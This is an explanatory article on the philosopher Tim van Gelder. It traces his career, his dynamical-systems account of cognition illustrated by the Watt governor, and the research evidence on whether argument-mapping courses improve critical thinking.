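# The Career and Work of Tim van Gelder

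## Who is Tim van Gelder, and what posts has he held?

Tim van Gelder is an Australian philosopher and cognitive scientist. In the 1990s he argued that the mind may work less like a digital computer and more like a physical system whose quantities change continuously and affect one another. He then built software and companies that help people diagram their arguments. Later he led a University of Melbourne project, funded by the US intelligence community, on how groups of analysts reason. He founded the university's Hunt Lab, a research group on intelligence analysis, and was its first director.

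These fields seldom overlap. Van Gelder started in cognitive science, in which psychologists, linguists, computer scientists, neuroscientists and philosophers jointly study the mind. The diagrams are argument maps, which show a claim, the reasons for it, the objections to it and how they connect. Intelligence analysts judge what is happening, or is about to happen, from incomplete and sometimes deliberately misleading information, usually to help a government decide what to do.

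Philosophers of mind mostly know van Gelder for his papers of the 1990s, while other people came across him through the software. On *About TvG*, the career page of his website, he quotes a testimonial from Martin Davies of the University of Melbourne, who thinks the mapping work made van Gelder famous. The same page has the fullest public list of his posts, with dated entries from 1983 to 2017.

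### Philosophy posts, 1983 to 1998

Van Gelder studied law and arts at the University of Melbourne, though he lists no law degree. He graduated in 1983 with honours in philosophy and won a university award, the Hastie Exhibition. Some biographies date this degree to 1984, which may be the year of the ceremony.

He then moved to the United States for a doctorate in philosophy at the University of Pittsburgh, and also did some study at nearby Carnegie Mellon University. His adviser was John Haugeland, a philosopher who wrote about artificial intelligence and whether a computer could have a mind. Van Gelder received his PhD in 1989 for his thesis, *Distributed Representation*, about a way of storing information in which each item is spread over many units and each unit helps to store many items.

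His first regular academic job was at Indiana University in Bloomington, where he was an assistant professor of philosophy from 1989 to 1993. His main collaborator there was Robert Port, a linguist who studied the timing of speech. They later edited a book together on the dynamical approach to the mind. Several others at Indiana were working along similar lines, including James Townsend, a mathematical psychologist, and Esther Thelen and Linda Smith, who studied how infants learn to move and think. Van Gelder was the philosopher among them, and much of what he published in the following years was philosophical commentary on their kind of research.

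In 1993 he returned to Australia on a Queen Elizabeth II Fellowship, a research post funded by the Australian Research Council. He spent the first year at the Australian National University in Canberra and the rest, from 1994 to 1998, at Melbourne. During the fellowship, he published his best-known papers on the dynamical hypothesis, the claim that cognitive agents are dynamical systems and that scientists can understand them as such.

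When the fellowship ended in 1998, van Gelder went part-time. He gives his title from that year as Principal Fellow in the University of Melbourne's philosophy department, at the level of associate professor. This may not have been an ordinary salaried job. In April 2024, the university's *Honorary Staff* list for the School of BioSciences had a category for principal fellows. If the philosophy department used the term in the same way, the title gave him a rank and an affiliation while he earned his living elsewhere.

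### The company years

In 2000 van Gelder and Paul Monk, a former Australian defence intelligence analyst, founded Austhink Consulting, which trained organisations in reasoning and advised them. He also founded The Reason Group with Andy Bulka, a software developer, and it released an argument-mapping program called Reason!Able. He continued his research during this period. The Australian Research Council awarded him a three-year grant in 2000 to look for affordable and effective ways of improving critical thinking, and in 2001 he won the Eureka Prize for Critical Thinking, one of a set of national Australian science awards.

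Austhink Software followed in 2004. Van Gelder raised venture capital for it in 2005 and 2008, and between those years he worked full time as its chief executive. The company released two mapping programs while he ran it, Rationale in 2006 and bCisive in 2008. In 2009 he returned to the consulting firm full time as managing director and principal consultant.

The Tax Institute, an Australian body for tax professionals, introduced van Gelder as a principal of Austhink Consulting who advised organisations "ranging from fund managers to football teams" on their thinking. In *Services*, van Gelder offers to run meetings where a group has to make a decision or settle a dispute, to coach people in argument and hypothesis testing, and to analyse complicated arguments for clients. By the time he wrote that page, the firm was called van Gelder & Monk. The name changed after October 2011, since van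 Gelder (2011) still signed himself Principal of Austhink Consulting in *What Do We Think?*.

That text, a draft chapter for a book by the Melbourne Sustainable Society Institute, also shows that he had kept a connection with the university, as he had become an associate of the institute in 2010. He proposed a national online forum to find out what the public, on reflection, wanted done about the big questions of sustainability. In 2012 he started a similar project, a non-profit debate website called YourView. Before the launch, the Australian news site Crikey reported that he wanted to bring into public life a measure of what people think once they are properly informed and have considered the main arguments, which ordinary opinion polls do not measure. He admitted to Crikey that "grandiose" might be the right word for the plan.

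### "Applied epistemologist"

Van Gelder writes that "applied epistemologist" would describe his occupation best, "except that few people know what it means". Epistemology is the branch of philosophy concerned with what knowledge is and when a person is justified in believing something. An applied epistemologist, in his sense, helps people with those questions when they have to act on the answers. For example, one might help a board work out whether the case for a merger holds up, or help an intelligence agency work out whether its analysts' evidence supports their conclusion.

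Academic philosophers use the phrase a little differently from van Gelder, who uses it for a job. In *Applied Epistemology*, the philosopher Alex Worsnip introduces a group of papers on the subject and treats it as a new and fast-growing subfield of epistemology. Both consider the name obscure, and Worsnip has met many people who are not quite sure what it refers to.

Others have kept using the label through several changes in his job title. The Tax Institute used it when he was a consultant, and The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, used it after he had returned to the university. The Conversation's profile traces his research from the philosophical foundations of cognitive science to critical thinking education, "intelligence augmentation" (extending people's own thinking with tools and methods) and deliberative democracy, the idea that public decisions should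 come from informed discussion.

### Return to the university

In 2017 van Gelder, a philosopher, became an Enterprise Research Fellow in the University of Melbourne's School of BioSciences, which has a sizeable group of people who study risk and judgement. As of June 2026, the school's *Academic Staff* list has nine people whose area is "risk analysis in biosecurity" and five under "analytical reasoning", alongside marine ecologists and geneticists.

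Mark Burgman, an ecologist with a background in risk who has worked on how to get reliable judgements from experts, was one of van Gelder's main collaborators at Melbourne in this period. He later held an honorary professorial fellowship in the school. Fiona Fidler, who studies how scientists work and how far other people can rely on their results, was another collaborator. Richard de Rozario worked with van Gelder on SWARM, the university's project on group reasoning in intelligence analysis, and later in the Hunt Lab.

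Van Gelder founded the lab as the Hunt Laboratory for Intelligence Research. It is named after Atlee Hunt, who became the first Secretary of Australia's Department of External Affairs in 1901 and, according to the lab, set up the country's first national intelligence capability. The lab's older website lists five people working under van Gelder: De Rozario, Morgan Saletta, Ariel Kruger, Ashley Barnett and Tamar Primoratz. Saletta and Kruger now run the lab. Saletta's interests include the history and philosophy of science, crowdsourcing and misinformation, which Kruger also works on. Barnett is a philosopher who has trained intelligence analysts for more than ten years, and Primoratz has overseen the rating of reasoning quality in several of the lab's studies.

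### His present role

Van Gelder no longer directs the lab. In August 2026 the Hunt Lab listed Saletta as director, Kruger as deputy director and van Gelder as "Lab Founder and Associate". The lab does not say what an associate does or whether the university pays him.

The university has not said publicly when the change happened. The Hunt Lab's training page still listed van Gelder as its director in March 2025, as did *Associate Professor Tim van Gelder*, a profile in the university's magazine Pursuit, in October 2025, and the lab's older website in January 2026. But universities leave old pages up for years, so none of this proves that he was still director on those dates.

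There is also little evidence that Saletta was director before August 2026. The University of Melbourne's *Research Prospectus* (2026), a guide to the school's research groups, lists the Hunt Lab under Saletta's name and does not mention van Gelder in the entry, but it does not call Saletta director. The university's *Dr Morgan Saletta* profile still did not include the directorship in July 2026, when Saletta may well have already held it. A handover in 2025 or the first half of 2026 seems most likely, though the evidence would look the same if it had happened earlier and nobody had updated the website.

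The lab has also changed its name. *Monitoring misinformation, building discernment* (Kruger, Howe and Saletta, 2026) lists Kruger and Saletta under the Hunt Laboratory for Intelligence and Security Studies. The name and the director may have changed at different times.

On his website, van Gelder describes himself in the present tense as an Enterprise Research Fellow and a principal in van Gelder & Monk. But the last dated entry is his appointment to the fellowship in 2017, and he does not mention the Hunt Lab, which he would almost certainly have included if he had kept the page up to date. The site is therefore good evidence for what he was doing in about 2017, but not for what he has done since.

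The fellowship has probably ended. The school's staff list for June 2026 includes another enterprise fellow, Anthony Boxshall, but not van Gelder. This is weak evidence, because the list also omits Kruger, who was deputy director of the lab two months later. It is unclear whether the firm, van Gelder & Monk, still takes clients. A Hunt Lab biography from van Gelder's time as director describes his work for large organisations as something he did before he joined the university.

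That short biography could also mislead readers into thinking that van Gelder first joined the university after a career in consulting. He had been a research fellow there from 1994 and kept a title in the philosophy department through his years at the company, so the biography makes sense only if "joining" means his 2017 appointment. The lab's training page is similarly wrong, or at least simplified, in crediting him with developing Rationale "at the University of Melbourne". By his own account, Austhink Software released it while he was the company's chief executive.

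Other disagreements come from outdated biographies. Some still list him as managing director of Austhink Consulting, a post he took up full time in 2009, though the firm has since changed its name. Some call him a co-founder of Austhink Software, while he says he founded it and names no partner. He is "Dr" on the lab's pages but "Associate Professor" in Pursuit. The higher title matches the level of the fellowship he took up in the philosophy department in 1998.

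## What did he argue about how the mind works?

When van Gelder began his doctorate, most cognitive scientists believed that thinking was a kind of computation. On this view, the brain holds symbols, as a digital computer does, and changes them step by step according to rules. Van Gelder first defended a rival model, the neural network, against the charge that it could not handle structured thoughts. By the mid-1990s he was arguing that the mind might not be a digital computer. His main example was the governor, the part that kept an eighteenth-century steam engine running at a steady speed.

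### Distributed representation

A neural network is a model made of many simple units joined by connections of different strengths. Researchers called connectionists use these models to explain the mind. Van Gelder's 1989 thesis at Pittsburgh was about distributed representation, the way these networks tend to store information.

As a toy example, suppose a system has to store the numbers 10 and 4 in two places. It could put one number in each place. Or it could put 7 in the first and 3 in the second, then get 10 back by adding them and 4 by subtracting. Each place then helps to store both numbers, though neither place holds 10 or 4 itself. If damage turns the 7 into a 6, the system gives back 9 and 3, so both answers are slightly wrong but neither is lost. Networks can do something similar with thousands of connections.

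Van Gelder argued that distributed representation, in which a network stores everything across the same units, is a basic kind of representation, alongside language and images. But it is hard to see how such a network could keep track of the parts of a thought.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pressed this problem in 1988. They started by observing that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. The standard view easily explains this. If the thought is something like a sentence in the head, it contains separate pieces for John, Mary and loving, and the brain can put them together in another order.

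Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that connectionists faced a dilemma. If their networks had no symbols that combine into larger ones, connectionists could not explain why thought is systematic. If the networks did have such symbols, they were only a new way to build the old symbol-using machine, and connectionism had added nothing to psychology.

Van Gelder replied in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* (1989) by distinguishing two ways a representation can have parts. In the familiar way, which he called concatenative, the whole physically contains its parts, as the logical formula "P&Q" contains "P". In the other way, which he called functional, the whole need not contain its parts, but there must be general and reliable processes for building it from them and for getting them out again. He developed the argument the next year in the journal *Cognitive Science*.

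His example was Gödel numbering, a method for turning logical formulas into numbers. If the symbol for "not" is given the number 3 and the symbol "P" the number 5, the code for "not P" is 2³ × 3⁵, or 1944. Dividing 1944 by 2 as often as possible (three times) and then by 3 (five times) recovers the 3 and the 5, though neither numeral appears in "1944". Van Gelder pointed out that every printed 5 has a flat top and that nothing in "1944" does.

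Van Gelder thought that some neural networks already worked on the same principle as Gödel numbering, though he called Gödel numbering itself impractical and nobody thinks the brain uses it. The computer scientist Jordan Pollack had trained a network to encode a sequence of items as a single pattern of activity and then recover the items in the right order. No part of the pattern was a copy of any item. Van Gelder's slogan was that "representations of structure need not be structured representations".

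This answers half of the dilemma, because it shows that a network can have recoverable parts without simply implementing a symbol machine. It does not explain why thought is systematic, because a network might pack and unpack "John loves Mary" and still fail on "Mary loves John" if nobody had trained it on that sentence. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin also argued in 1990 that parts which are not physically present cannot cause anything, so they cannot explain what a system does.

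Van Gelder came to accept that the matter was unsettled. Several modellers had offered networks as answers to the challenge, but Niklasson and van Gelder (1994), in *On being systematically connectionist*, wrote that it was generally unclear whether these networks met it. Phillips (1994), in *Connectionism and Systematicity*, argued that the standard types of network could not show strong systematicity, which roughly means handling a word in a position where it never appeared in training. Phillips also denied that the distinction between concatenative and functional parts was the critical issue.

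### The Watt governor

Van Gelder's best-known paper, "What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?", came out in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 1995. In it he tried to offer an alternative to the view that the mind was a computer, which many people held partly because they could not imagine what else it could be. He began with an engineering problem.

A steam engine that drives looms has to turn at a steady speed. But the steam pressure varies, and so does the load, since connecting another loom makes the engine work harder. Something has to keep adjusting the throttle valve, which lets in the steam. A programmer today might design a device that repeats these steps:

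1. Measure the engine's speed.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If they differ, measure the steam pressure and calculate how far to move the valve.
4. Move the valve, then start again.

This governor computes by working in sequence on symbols for the speed and the pressure, and it has separate components for measuring, calculating and adjusting. Van Gelder thought these features normally occurred together.

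James Watt's governor, from the late eighteenth century, has none of these steps. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball on the end. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outward and a linkage closes the valve a little. Less steam gets in and the engine slows. When it slows too much, the arms drop and the valve opens again.

Van Gelder described the arms with an equation, which Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, also uses and explains term by term:

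d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r (dθ/dt)

Here θ is the angle between an arm and the spindle, t is time, ω is the speed of the engine, and n is the gearing constant, so nω is the speed of the spindle. The strength of gravity is g, the length of an arm is l, and the friction at the hinge is r. The left side is the acceleration of the arm. On the right, the first term is the outward pull from the spinning, the second is gravity pulling the arm back down, and the third is friction slowing it.

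If the spindle turns at a constant speed, the arm eventually comes to rest at some angle. Its velocity and acceleration are then zero, which leaves (nω)² cos θ sin θ = (g/l) sin θ. Unless the arm is hanging straight down, sin θ is not zero and it cancels, so:

cos θ = g / (l(nω)²)

If an arm is half a metre long and the spindle turns at 5 radians per second, or about 48 turns a minute, then cos θ is 9.81 / (0.5 × 25), or about 0.785, and the arm settles near 38°. At 6 radians per second, cos θ is about 0.545 and the arm settles near 57°. A 20% increase in speed therefore raises the arm by 19 degrees, which makes the device quite sensitive in this range. Below about 4.4 radians per second, the formula gives a cosine greater than 1, which no angle can have, and the arm hangs straight down.

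In a working engine, though, the speed keeps changing while the arm settles. The arm moves the valve, which changes the flow of steam and so the engine's speed, which in turn moves the arm. The arm's angle and the engine's speed each continuously affect how the other changes, a relationship van Gelder called coupling. The governor therefore has no separate steps of measuring the speed and adjusting the valve.

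Weinberger corrects one part of the usual account, including van Gelder's version. Watt's governor matches the supply of steam to the load rather than holding the speed constant. Under a heavier load, the arms must sit lower to let in more steam, and they sit lower only if the engine turns more slowly. The speed therefore shifts somewhat with the load. The computational governor keeps adjusting until it reaches the desired speed, so the two devices do slightly different jobs. This hardly damages van Gelder's argument, since Watt's governor worked well enough for industry without calculating anything.

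### From engines to minds

The governor shows that a system can do a job without computing, even when the job seems to require computation. It cannot establish that the mind works that way, and van Gelder claimed only that the alternative was viable. For evidence about people, he turned to a model of decision-making by his Indiana colleague James Townsend and the psychologist Jerome Busemeyer.

The model, called motivational oscillatory theory, describes a person (or animal) and one desirable object, such as food. Its equations describe how strong the motivation is, how much the person has consumed, how much they prefer to act, and how far they are from the object, all of which change together. Hunger raises the preference for eating, the person approaches and eats, the motivation falls, and later it builds up again. The model never lists the options and calculates which is best.

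Van Gelder called choosing between options "surely a high-level cognitive task, if anything is". Eliasmith (1997), in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*, replied that van Gelder's example was a model of deciding to eat, which every animal does, and that it did little to explain difficult human decisions. Eliasmith also noted that Busemeyer and Townsend called their own work computational.

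The first criticism is fair for the example, but less so for the research behind it. Busemeyer and Townsend had a broader model, decision field theory, for choices with uncertain outcomes. In that model, a person's preference for each action grows or fades as their attention moves between the possible gains and losses, and they act when one preference passes a threshold. Because this process takes time, the model can predict how long people take to decide as well as what they choose. A model that only compares the final value of each option cannot predict how long the decision takes.

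Port and van Gelder collected more work of this kind in *Mind as Motion* (1995). Townsend and Busemeyer wrote the chapter on decisions, Esther Thelen wrote on development, and other chapters covered skilled movement, the sounds of speech, language and robots. The editors wrote a long introduction, "It's About Time". Reviewing the book for *Times Higher Education*, Clifford found that all the chapters shared the belief that dynamics is the best way to understand natural cognitive systems. But Clifford also noticed that some of the models were neural networks, and so were connectionist as well. Jeffrey Elman's chapter on language used one of these.

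### The dynamical hypothesis

In 1998 van Gelder published a more careful statement of his view in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. He now defined the dynamical hypothesis as two claims. The first is that, for every kind of cognitive task a person or animal performs, the system responsible is a dynamical one. The second is that scientists can and should explain cognition with dynamical models and the mathematics that goes with them. The first could be true and the second false if the mind were a dynamical system too complicated for anyone to model.

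Van Gelder's definition of a dynamical system requires that the distances between its states matter to its behaviour. If anything that changes over time counted, the hypothesis would be trivially true. An arm at 40° is close to an arm at 41° and behaves much like it. In a digital computer, two symbols on the tape are either the same or different, and being "close" has no effect. The length of time between steps usually has no effect either. Van Gelder remarked that one could label the steps of a computation with names from the New York telephone directory instead of numbers and lose nothing.

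This also dealt with the objection that computers are themselves dynamical systems, since their circuits have voltages that change continuously. Van Gelder agreed about the circuits, but his hypothesis was about the highest level relevant to explaining the task, and a computer doing someone's taxes is a digital system at that level. He claimed that people are dynamical at the corresponding level, where psychologists talk about preferences and decisions.

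One of his examples was an experiment by Scott Kelso on wagging the two index fingers. At low speeds people can wag them in step or alternately. As they speed up, the alternating pattern breaks down and the fingers fall into step. Kelso and his colleagues explained this with one variable, φ, which is how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle:

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Both patterns are possible resting points, because the right-hand side is zero at φ = 0° (in step) and at φ = 180° (alternating). After a slight nudge, fingers moving in step always return to that pattern, but alternating fingers return to theirs only while b is more than a quarter of a. The ratio of b to a falls as the fingers move faster, so at some speed the alternating pattern becomes unstable and disappears. The model therefore explains a sudden change in behaviour without any instruction to switch.

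Van Gelder also argued more generally that thinking happens in real time and that getting the timing right is often part of doing the task well, whereas computational models usually keep only the order of the steps. He added that the brain, the body and the environment are probably best described in dynamical terms, and that it would be easier to connect cognition to them if it were dynamical too. But he called the hypothesis an open empirical question, admitted that researchers had not yet tried to model many aspects of cognition dynamically, and was ready to allow exceptions, such as mental arithmetic if it turned out to be symbol manipulation.

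Some who replied saw no need to choose between computational and dynamical ideas. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *Theories of structure versus theories of change*, argued that a full account of cognition would need both. She thought the important problem was how structures that process information can emerge in a complex dynamical system.

### A single device or a class of machines?

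In the 1995 paper, van Gelder suggested that minds might be more like the governor than like a Turing machine, Alan Turing's imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Eliasmith thought the comparison failed. Mathematicians have proved that the Turing machine, a mathematical object, is equivalent to the other members of a well-defined class. But the governor is a single physical device, and there is no way to tell which other systems are relevantly similar to it, so comparing the mind to a governor tells us little.

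This criticism of the 1995 paper seems right. Whether or not van Gelder had Eliasmith in mind, he largely fixed the problem in the 1998 paper by defining the class of dynamical systems directly instead of relying on the governor. But the class is so broad that it includes the solar system as well as the mind, so he had to add that cognitive agents are dynamical systems of special kinds, which researchers would have to identify case by case.

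Eliasmith also objected to van Gelder's use of the word "computation". Van Gelder had used it to mean the manipulation of symbols, so he had counted connectionist models as non-computational, although connectionists say their networks compute. In 1998 van Gelder accepted the wider use and wrote that dynamical systems can compute without being digital computers. That makes his view easier to defend, but less radical than the 1995 title "What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?" suggests, since the answer could now be another sort of computation.

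### Does the governor represent speed?

Van Gelder held that the arm angle does not represent the engine speed. His main reason was that the equations already describe their relationship, and calling one a representation of the other adds nothing. He also pointed out that the angle matches the speed only when the system has settled. In the example above, if the spindle jumped from 5 to 6 radians per second, the arm would still be at 38° for a moment, the angle for the old speed.

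The philosopher William Bechtel disagreed in a 1998 paper. He argued that the arm angle does represent the speed, because it stands in for the speed and the valve uses it that way, and that any explanation of how the governor works would have to mention this. Tonneau, a psychologist at the University of Minho in Portugal, has since taken up the dispute. In the 2015 psychology blog post *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)*, a writer who had praised the governor argument years earlier concluded after reading Bechtel that part of it might be wrong.

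Bechtel probably has the stronger argument. A thermometer also lags behind the temperature, and it still represents it. Weinberger, who is not trying to settle the question, describes the arms as a sensor for engine speed and finds that ignoring their response time changes little in the analysis. In that case the angle matches the speed nearly all the time. But van Gelder can concede this point and keep the more important one, that even if the arm angle is a representation, it is not a symbol, and the governor does not apply rules to it in sequence. He would have to give up the claim that these features normally occur together.

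Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio had raised a different objection to arguments of this kind against representation in 1994. The governor is in constant physical contact with the thing it controls, but people often think about things that are absent, such as next year's holiday, or that never happened. They also respond to properties with no common physical form, such as value, since valuable objects need not look or feel alike. Clark and Toribio called such problems "representation-hungry" because it is hard to see how anyone could solve them without something inside the head that stands for what is missing. Success with governors and simple robots is therefore weak evidence about this sort of thinking.

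Van Gelder argued that a dynamical system can have representations. He never accepted the extreme view that the mind has none, though some of his readers attributed it to him. In 1995 he warned that the dynamical approach might look doomed if it gave up representations. He suggested that a representation could be a state that the system tends to settle into, or the path it takes through its possible states. In 1998 he agreed that most kinds of cognition need complex internal structures, and he drew on his earlier work on compositionality to argue that a dynamical system could have them without containing symbols.

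Eliasmith objected that this was so permissive that the governor might qualify as representational, which van Gelder had denied. Van Gelder never gave a clear test for when a state of a dynamical system is a representation. His reply to Clark and Toribio shows that the dynamical approach is not ruled out for planning or imagination, but it does not provide a model of either.

Researchers still use the approach, though it has not replaced the computational one. In a chapter for *The Cambridge Handbook of Computational Cognitive Science*, Schoner (2023) presents the dynamical systems perspective and cites *Mind as Motion*. In dynamic field theory, which Schoner helped develop, activity changes continuously across a population of neurons, and a stable peak of activity can represent, for example, an object's position.

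## Does the argument mapping he promoted improve reasoning?

Van Gelder set up the Reason! project at the University of Melbourne in 1998, according to a company-era biography on the technology news site eWeek. It aimed to find a better way of teaching critical thinking. Students in its courses improved a good deal, and faster than students in most of the courses the project compared them with. It is less clear that the argument maps were the reason, because the students also practised a lot.

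### Reasoning as a skill

Van Gelder thought most people stop improving at reasoning long before they are good at it. In *Cultivating Expertise in Informal Reasoning* (2004), van Gelder, Bissett and Cumming cited the psychologist Deanna Kuhn, who had asked a wide range of people for evidence for their opinions on controversial subjects. In over half of the cases, the people she asked gave nothing that counted as evidence, good or bad.

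Van Gelder and his colleagues drew their explanation from the psychologist Anders Ericsson, who studied elite performers in many fields. Ericsson found that these performers had put in thousands of hours of what he called deliberate practice. They did exercises designed to improve one part of their performance, repeated them until they had mastered them, then moved on to harder ones, with a coach to correct them. Someone who just plays social tennis can go for years without improving. Van Gelder's team proposed that reasoning also takes deliberate practice to improve, so academics, who reason for a living, should not expect to get much better at it just by doing their jobs. In *Teaching Critical Thinking*, van Gelder (2005) added that people have to practise transferring the skill.

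A lecturer with 150 students cannot coach each of them, so van Gelder turned to software in which students diagram every argument they work on. The program limits what they can do at each step and offers some hints. Because the diagram shows their reasoning, a tutor can point to the exact box where it goes wrong, and students can check their work against a model answer.

### A short argument as a map

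Twardy, in *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking*, describes a homework exercise from the Melbourne course. An academic had claimed that Shakespeare was really an Italian. A reader from Cairns wrote a letter to the editor asking whether Isaac Asimov must then have been a Martian, since almost all of his novels are set in outer space. One way to map the dispute is:

- Claim: Shakespeare was Italian.
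  - Reason: Almost half of his plays are set in Italy.
  - Unstated co-premise (part of the same reason): [A writer who sets that many works in a place comes from there.]
    - Objection to the co-premise: Almost all of Asimov's novels are set in outer space, and he did not come from there.

The co-premise is in brackets because the letter writer left it out. Students learned to find such gaps with rules devised by Neil Thomason, one of van Gelder's Melbourne colleagues. Under the "Holding Hands" rule, every important term in one premise must also appear in another premise or in the conclusion. The reason mentions where the plays are set and the claim does not, so another premise has to connect a play's setting with its author's nationality. Once that premise is written down, readers can easily see that the objection targets it and not the fact about the plays.

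The most common mistake was to draw the two premises as separate reasons. This implies that either could support the claim if the other failed, but the fact about the plays doesn't support the claim without the co-premise. Twardy found that even very bright students got this wrong surprisingly often. The students also disagreed about what the conclusion of the Shakespeare letter was.

### The software and the companies

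People had drawn argument maps on paper for a century or more, but changing a map meant redrawing it. Van Gelder's first mapping program, Reason!Able, redrew the map automatically but left students to judge the argument. They could rate each part, and the program colored strong reasons bright green, strong objections bright red, and weaker ones a paler shade. For claims with no further reasons beneath them, students had to choose a ground for belief, such as expert opinion or eyewitness testimony.

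Austhink Consulting took the method to organisations, and its clients included major parts of the US intelligence community, according to the eWeek biography. Austhink Software later replaced Reason!Able with Rationale. Although companies and government agencies used the method, the evidence on mapping comes mainly from university courses.

### What the Melbourne tests found

The main test was the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, which has 34 multiple-choice questions. In the 2004 paper, 232 students from the 2002 and 2003 classes took it before and after a 12-week course, and their average score rose from 18.82 to 22.40.

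A gain of 3.58 questions means little to anyone who does not know the test. Researchers therefore divide the gain by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. In a typical bell-shaped distribution, about 68% of people score within one standard deviation of the average. The result is an effect size called Cohen's d. The test's manual gives a standard deviation of 4.46, so:

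d = (22.40 − 18.82) / 4.46 = 0.80

A student who started in the middle of the group and gained that much would finish with a score higher than 79% of the group's starting scores. By the usual rule of thumb, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

The study had no control group, and first-year students improve somewhat whatever they study. Van Gelder and colleagues estimated from other research that their students would have gained about 0.3 without the course, which leaves about 0.5 for the course itself. Of the 292 students who enrolled, 60 did not complete both tests. If those 60 were less committed than the rest, the average gain is somewhat too high.

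Some comparison classes did exist. Donohue, van Gelder and colleagues (2002), in *Reason! Project Studies, 1999-2002*, tested these groups at Melbourne and at nearby Monash University:

| Class | Students | Test | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne, traditional critical thinking, 1999 | 46 | Watson-Glaser | 0.02 |
| Melbourne, prototype of the Reason! course, 1999 | 53 | Watson-Glaser | 0.39 |
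| Melbourne, Reason! course, 2000 | 50 | California | 0.89 |
| Melbourne, Reason! course, 2001 | 114 | California | 0.89 |
| Melbourne, Reason! course, 2002 | 117 | California | 0.73 |
| Monash, philosophy, 2001 | 61 | California | 0.29 |
| Monash, half philosophy and half critical thinking, 2001 | 174 | California | 0.29 |
| Melbourne, history and philosophy of science, 2001 | 42 | California | 0.34 |

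The two 1999 classes may be the fairest comparison, because van Gelder taught both as versions of the same course. In the California groups, every class started with an average between 18 and 20, so the Reason! students started at about the same level as the others. But nobody assigned students to classes at random, and the classes differed in teacher, content and probably student effort.

The project also set a written test in 2000 and 2001. Independent markers, who did not know whether a student had written an answer before or after the course, found gains too but disagreed about their size. For the 62 students in 2000, one marker's scores gave an effect of 0.54 and the other's gave 1.13. No comparison class took the written test.

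There is a little evidence that the gains last. Twenty students from the 2001 class retook the California test more than nine months after the course, and their average was 23.7, the same as when the course ended. But they were volunteers from a class of 114.

### Where "0.7 to 0.85" comes from

People often quote gains of 0.7 to 0.85 standard deviations for argument mapping. That wording comes from Twardy, who was initially a sceptic. He was at Monash when its philosophers agreed to compare their results with Melbourne's and did much worse. Twardy suspected that van Gelder's enthusiasm for his own method explained much of the difference. To test this, he took over the Melbourne course in 2002. He was an inexperienced lecturer and, by his own account, taught the first half poorly, but the class still gained 0.72 standard deviations.

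Twardy then wrote that Reason! classes had shown consistent gains of 0.7 to 0.85. This range matches the project's results for 2000, 2001 and 2002, which are 0.84, 0.82 and 0.72 when each class's gain is divided by the spread of its own initial scores. The range therefore describes three classes in one course at one university. Twardy's class also supplied half of the students in the 2004 paper, so the two publications are not independent evidence.

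Van Gelder (2015) reported the same two numbers, with a different meaning, in a later review, *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills*. He pooled 26 before-and-after studies from Australia, Europe and the United States, many of them unpublished, and gave larger studies more weight. The average gain was about 0.7, and it was 0.85 in the 15 studies where mapping was the main activity, students had plenty of homework and the instructors were good at mapping.

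Van Gelder then subtracted 0.11 for the improvement that a semester at university would bring anyway, which left about 0.6, or 0.7 for the intensive courses. In 2004 he and his colleagues had put that improvement at about 0.3, which would reduce the gain from the intensive courses to about 0.55. This is still a worthwhile gain, but its estimated size depends heavily on the figure subtracted, which comes from other people's students.

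He also cited an average effect of 0.34 for college teaching of critical thinking in general, about half the average for mapping, but the studies behind the two averages used different students and tests. Van Gelder called his review work in progress and wrote that nobody had run a large randomised trial comparing mapping with another kind of critical thinking course.

### Studies by other researchers

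The best evidence from outside van Gelder's own group comes from Princeton University. Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, taught first-year students in a seminar to map arguments from professional philosophy papers. Between 2013 and 2017, 105 students took the seminar, in classes of 15. The researchers compared them with 56 other first-year students, recruited mainly from those who wanted to join but could not get a place. Van Gelder was not an author, but one of the four researchers, Eva van der Brugge, was at the University of Melbourne, so the study is not completely separate from the Melbourne work.

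Both groups took logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, twice, 85 days apart. The seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly the second time, and the other students 0.48 more. The paper reports this difference as an effect size of 0.71, almost the same as the Melbourne figures, but that number seems to be the difference in gains divided by the spread of the gains. Dividing by the spread of the students' scores instead, as van Gelder did, gives about 0.5.

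The seminar students had also started with lower scores, and people with low scores tend to improve more. When the researchers adjusted for this, the seminar's advantage fell to about 1.5 questions, or a little under 0.4 on van Gelder's scale, which is roughly half the headline figure. The effect was still statistically clear.

A marker also graded 15 essays by seminar students and 44 by students in a large philosophy lecture course, without knowing which students had taken the seminar. The seminar students' essays were better organised and more accurate about the arguments. This was a single comparison with no essays from before the course, so some of the difference may already have existed.

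Other results are mixed. *Promoting Critical Thinking Through Argument Mapping*, by Crudele and Raffaghelli, found that students at an Italian university improved over three rounds of testing, but the study had no comparison group. A series of social media posts, *Can #AI improve team-based #argumentation beyond the benefits of group work*, reports that Javier Hidalgo's students did not score significantly better after a mapping course. The posts also describe a study of 115 high-school students in which those who were better at mapping were not better at critical thinking.

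Nick Byrd, a cognitive scientist at Geisinger College of Health Sciences who once worked with Cullen, appears to have written the posts. Byrd has run waitlist-controlled trials of argument mapping, in which every student gets the training but some get it later and serve as the comparison group while they wait. The posts describe two semesters of trials that kept the instructor, topic, classroom and teaching style the same, which most of the earlier studies did not do. Byrd presented the work at conferences in 2024 and 2025 and lists the paper as under review. The posts describe the results as surprising but do not report whether mapping helped.

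### The map or the practice?

Twardy and van Gelder disagreed about which part of the method mattered most. Twardy guessed that it was the maps, because some traditional courses probably set as much practice and did not get the same results. In *How do you help your students to achieve really worthwhile gains* (2006), van Gelder gave practice priority and renamed the method "Lots of Argument Mapping Practice", or LAMP. He complained that researchers elsewhere kept the maps, dropped most of the practice and then found weaker results.

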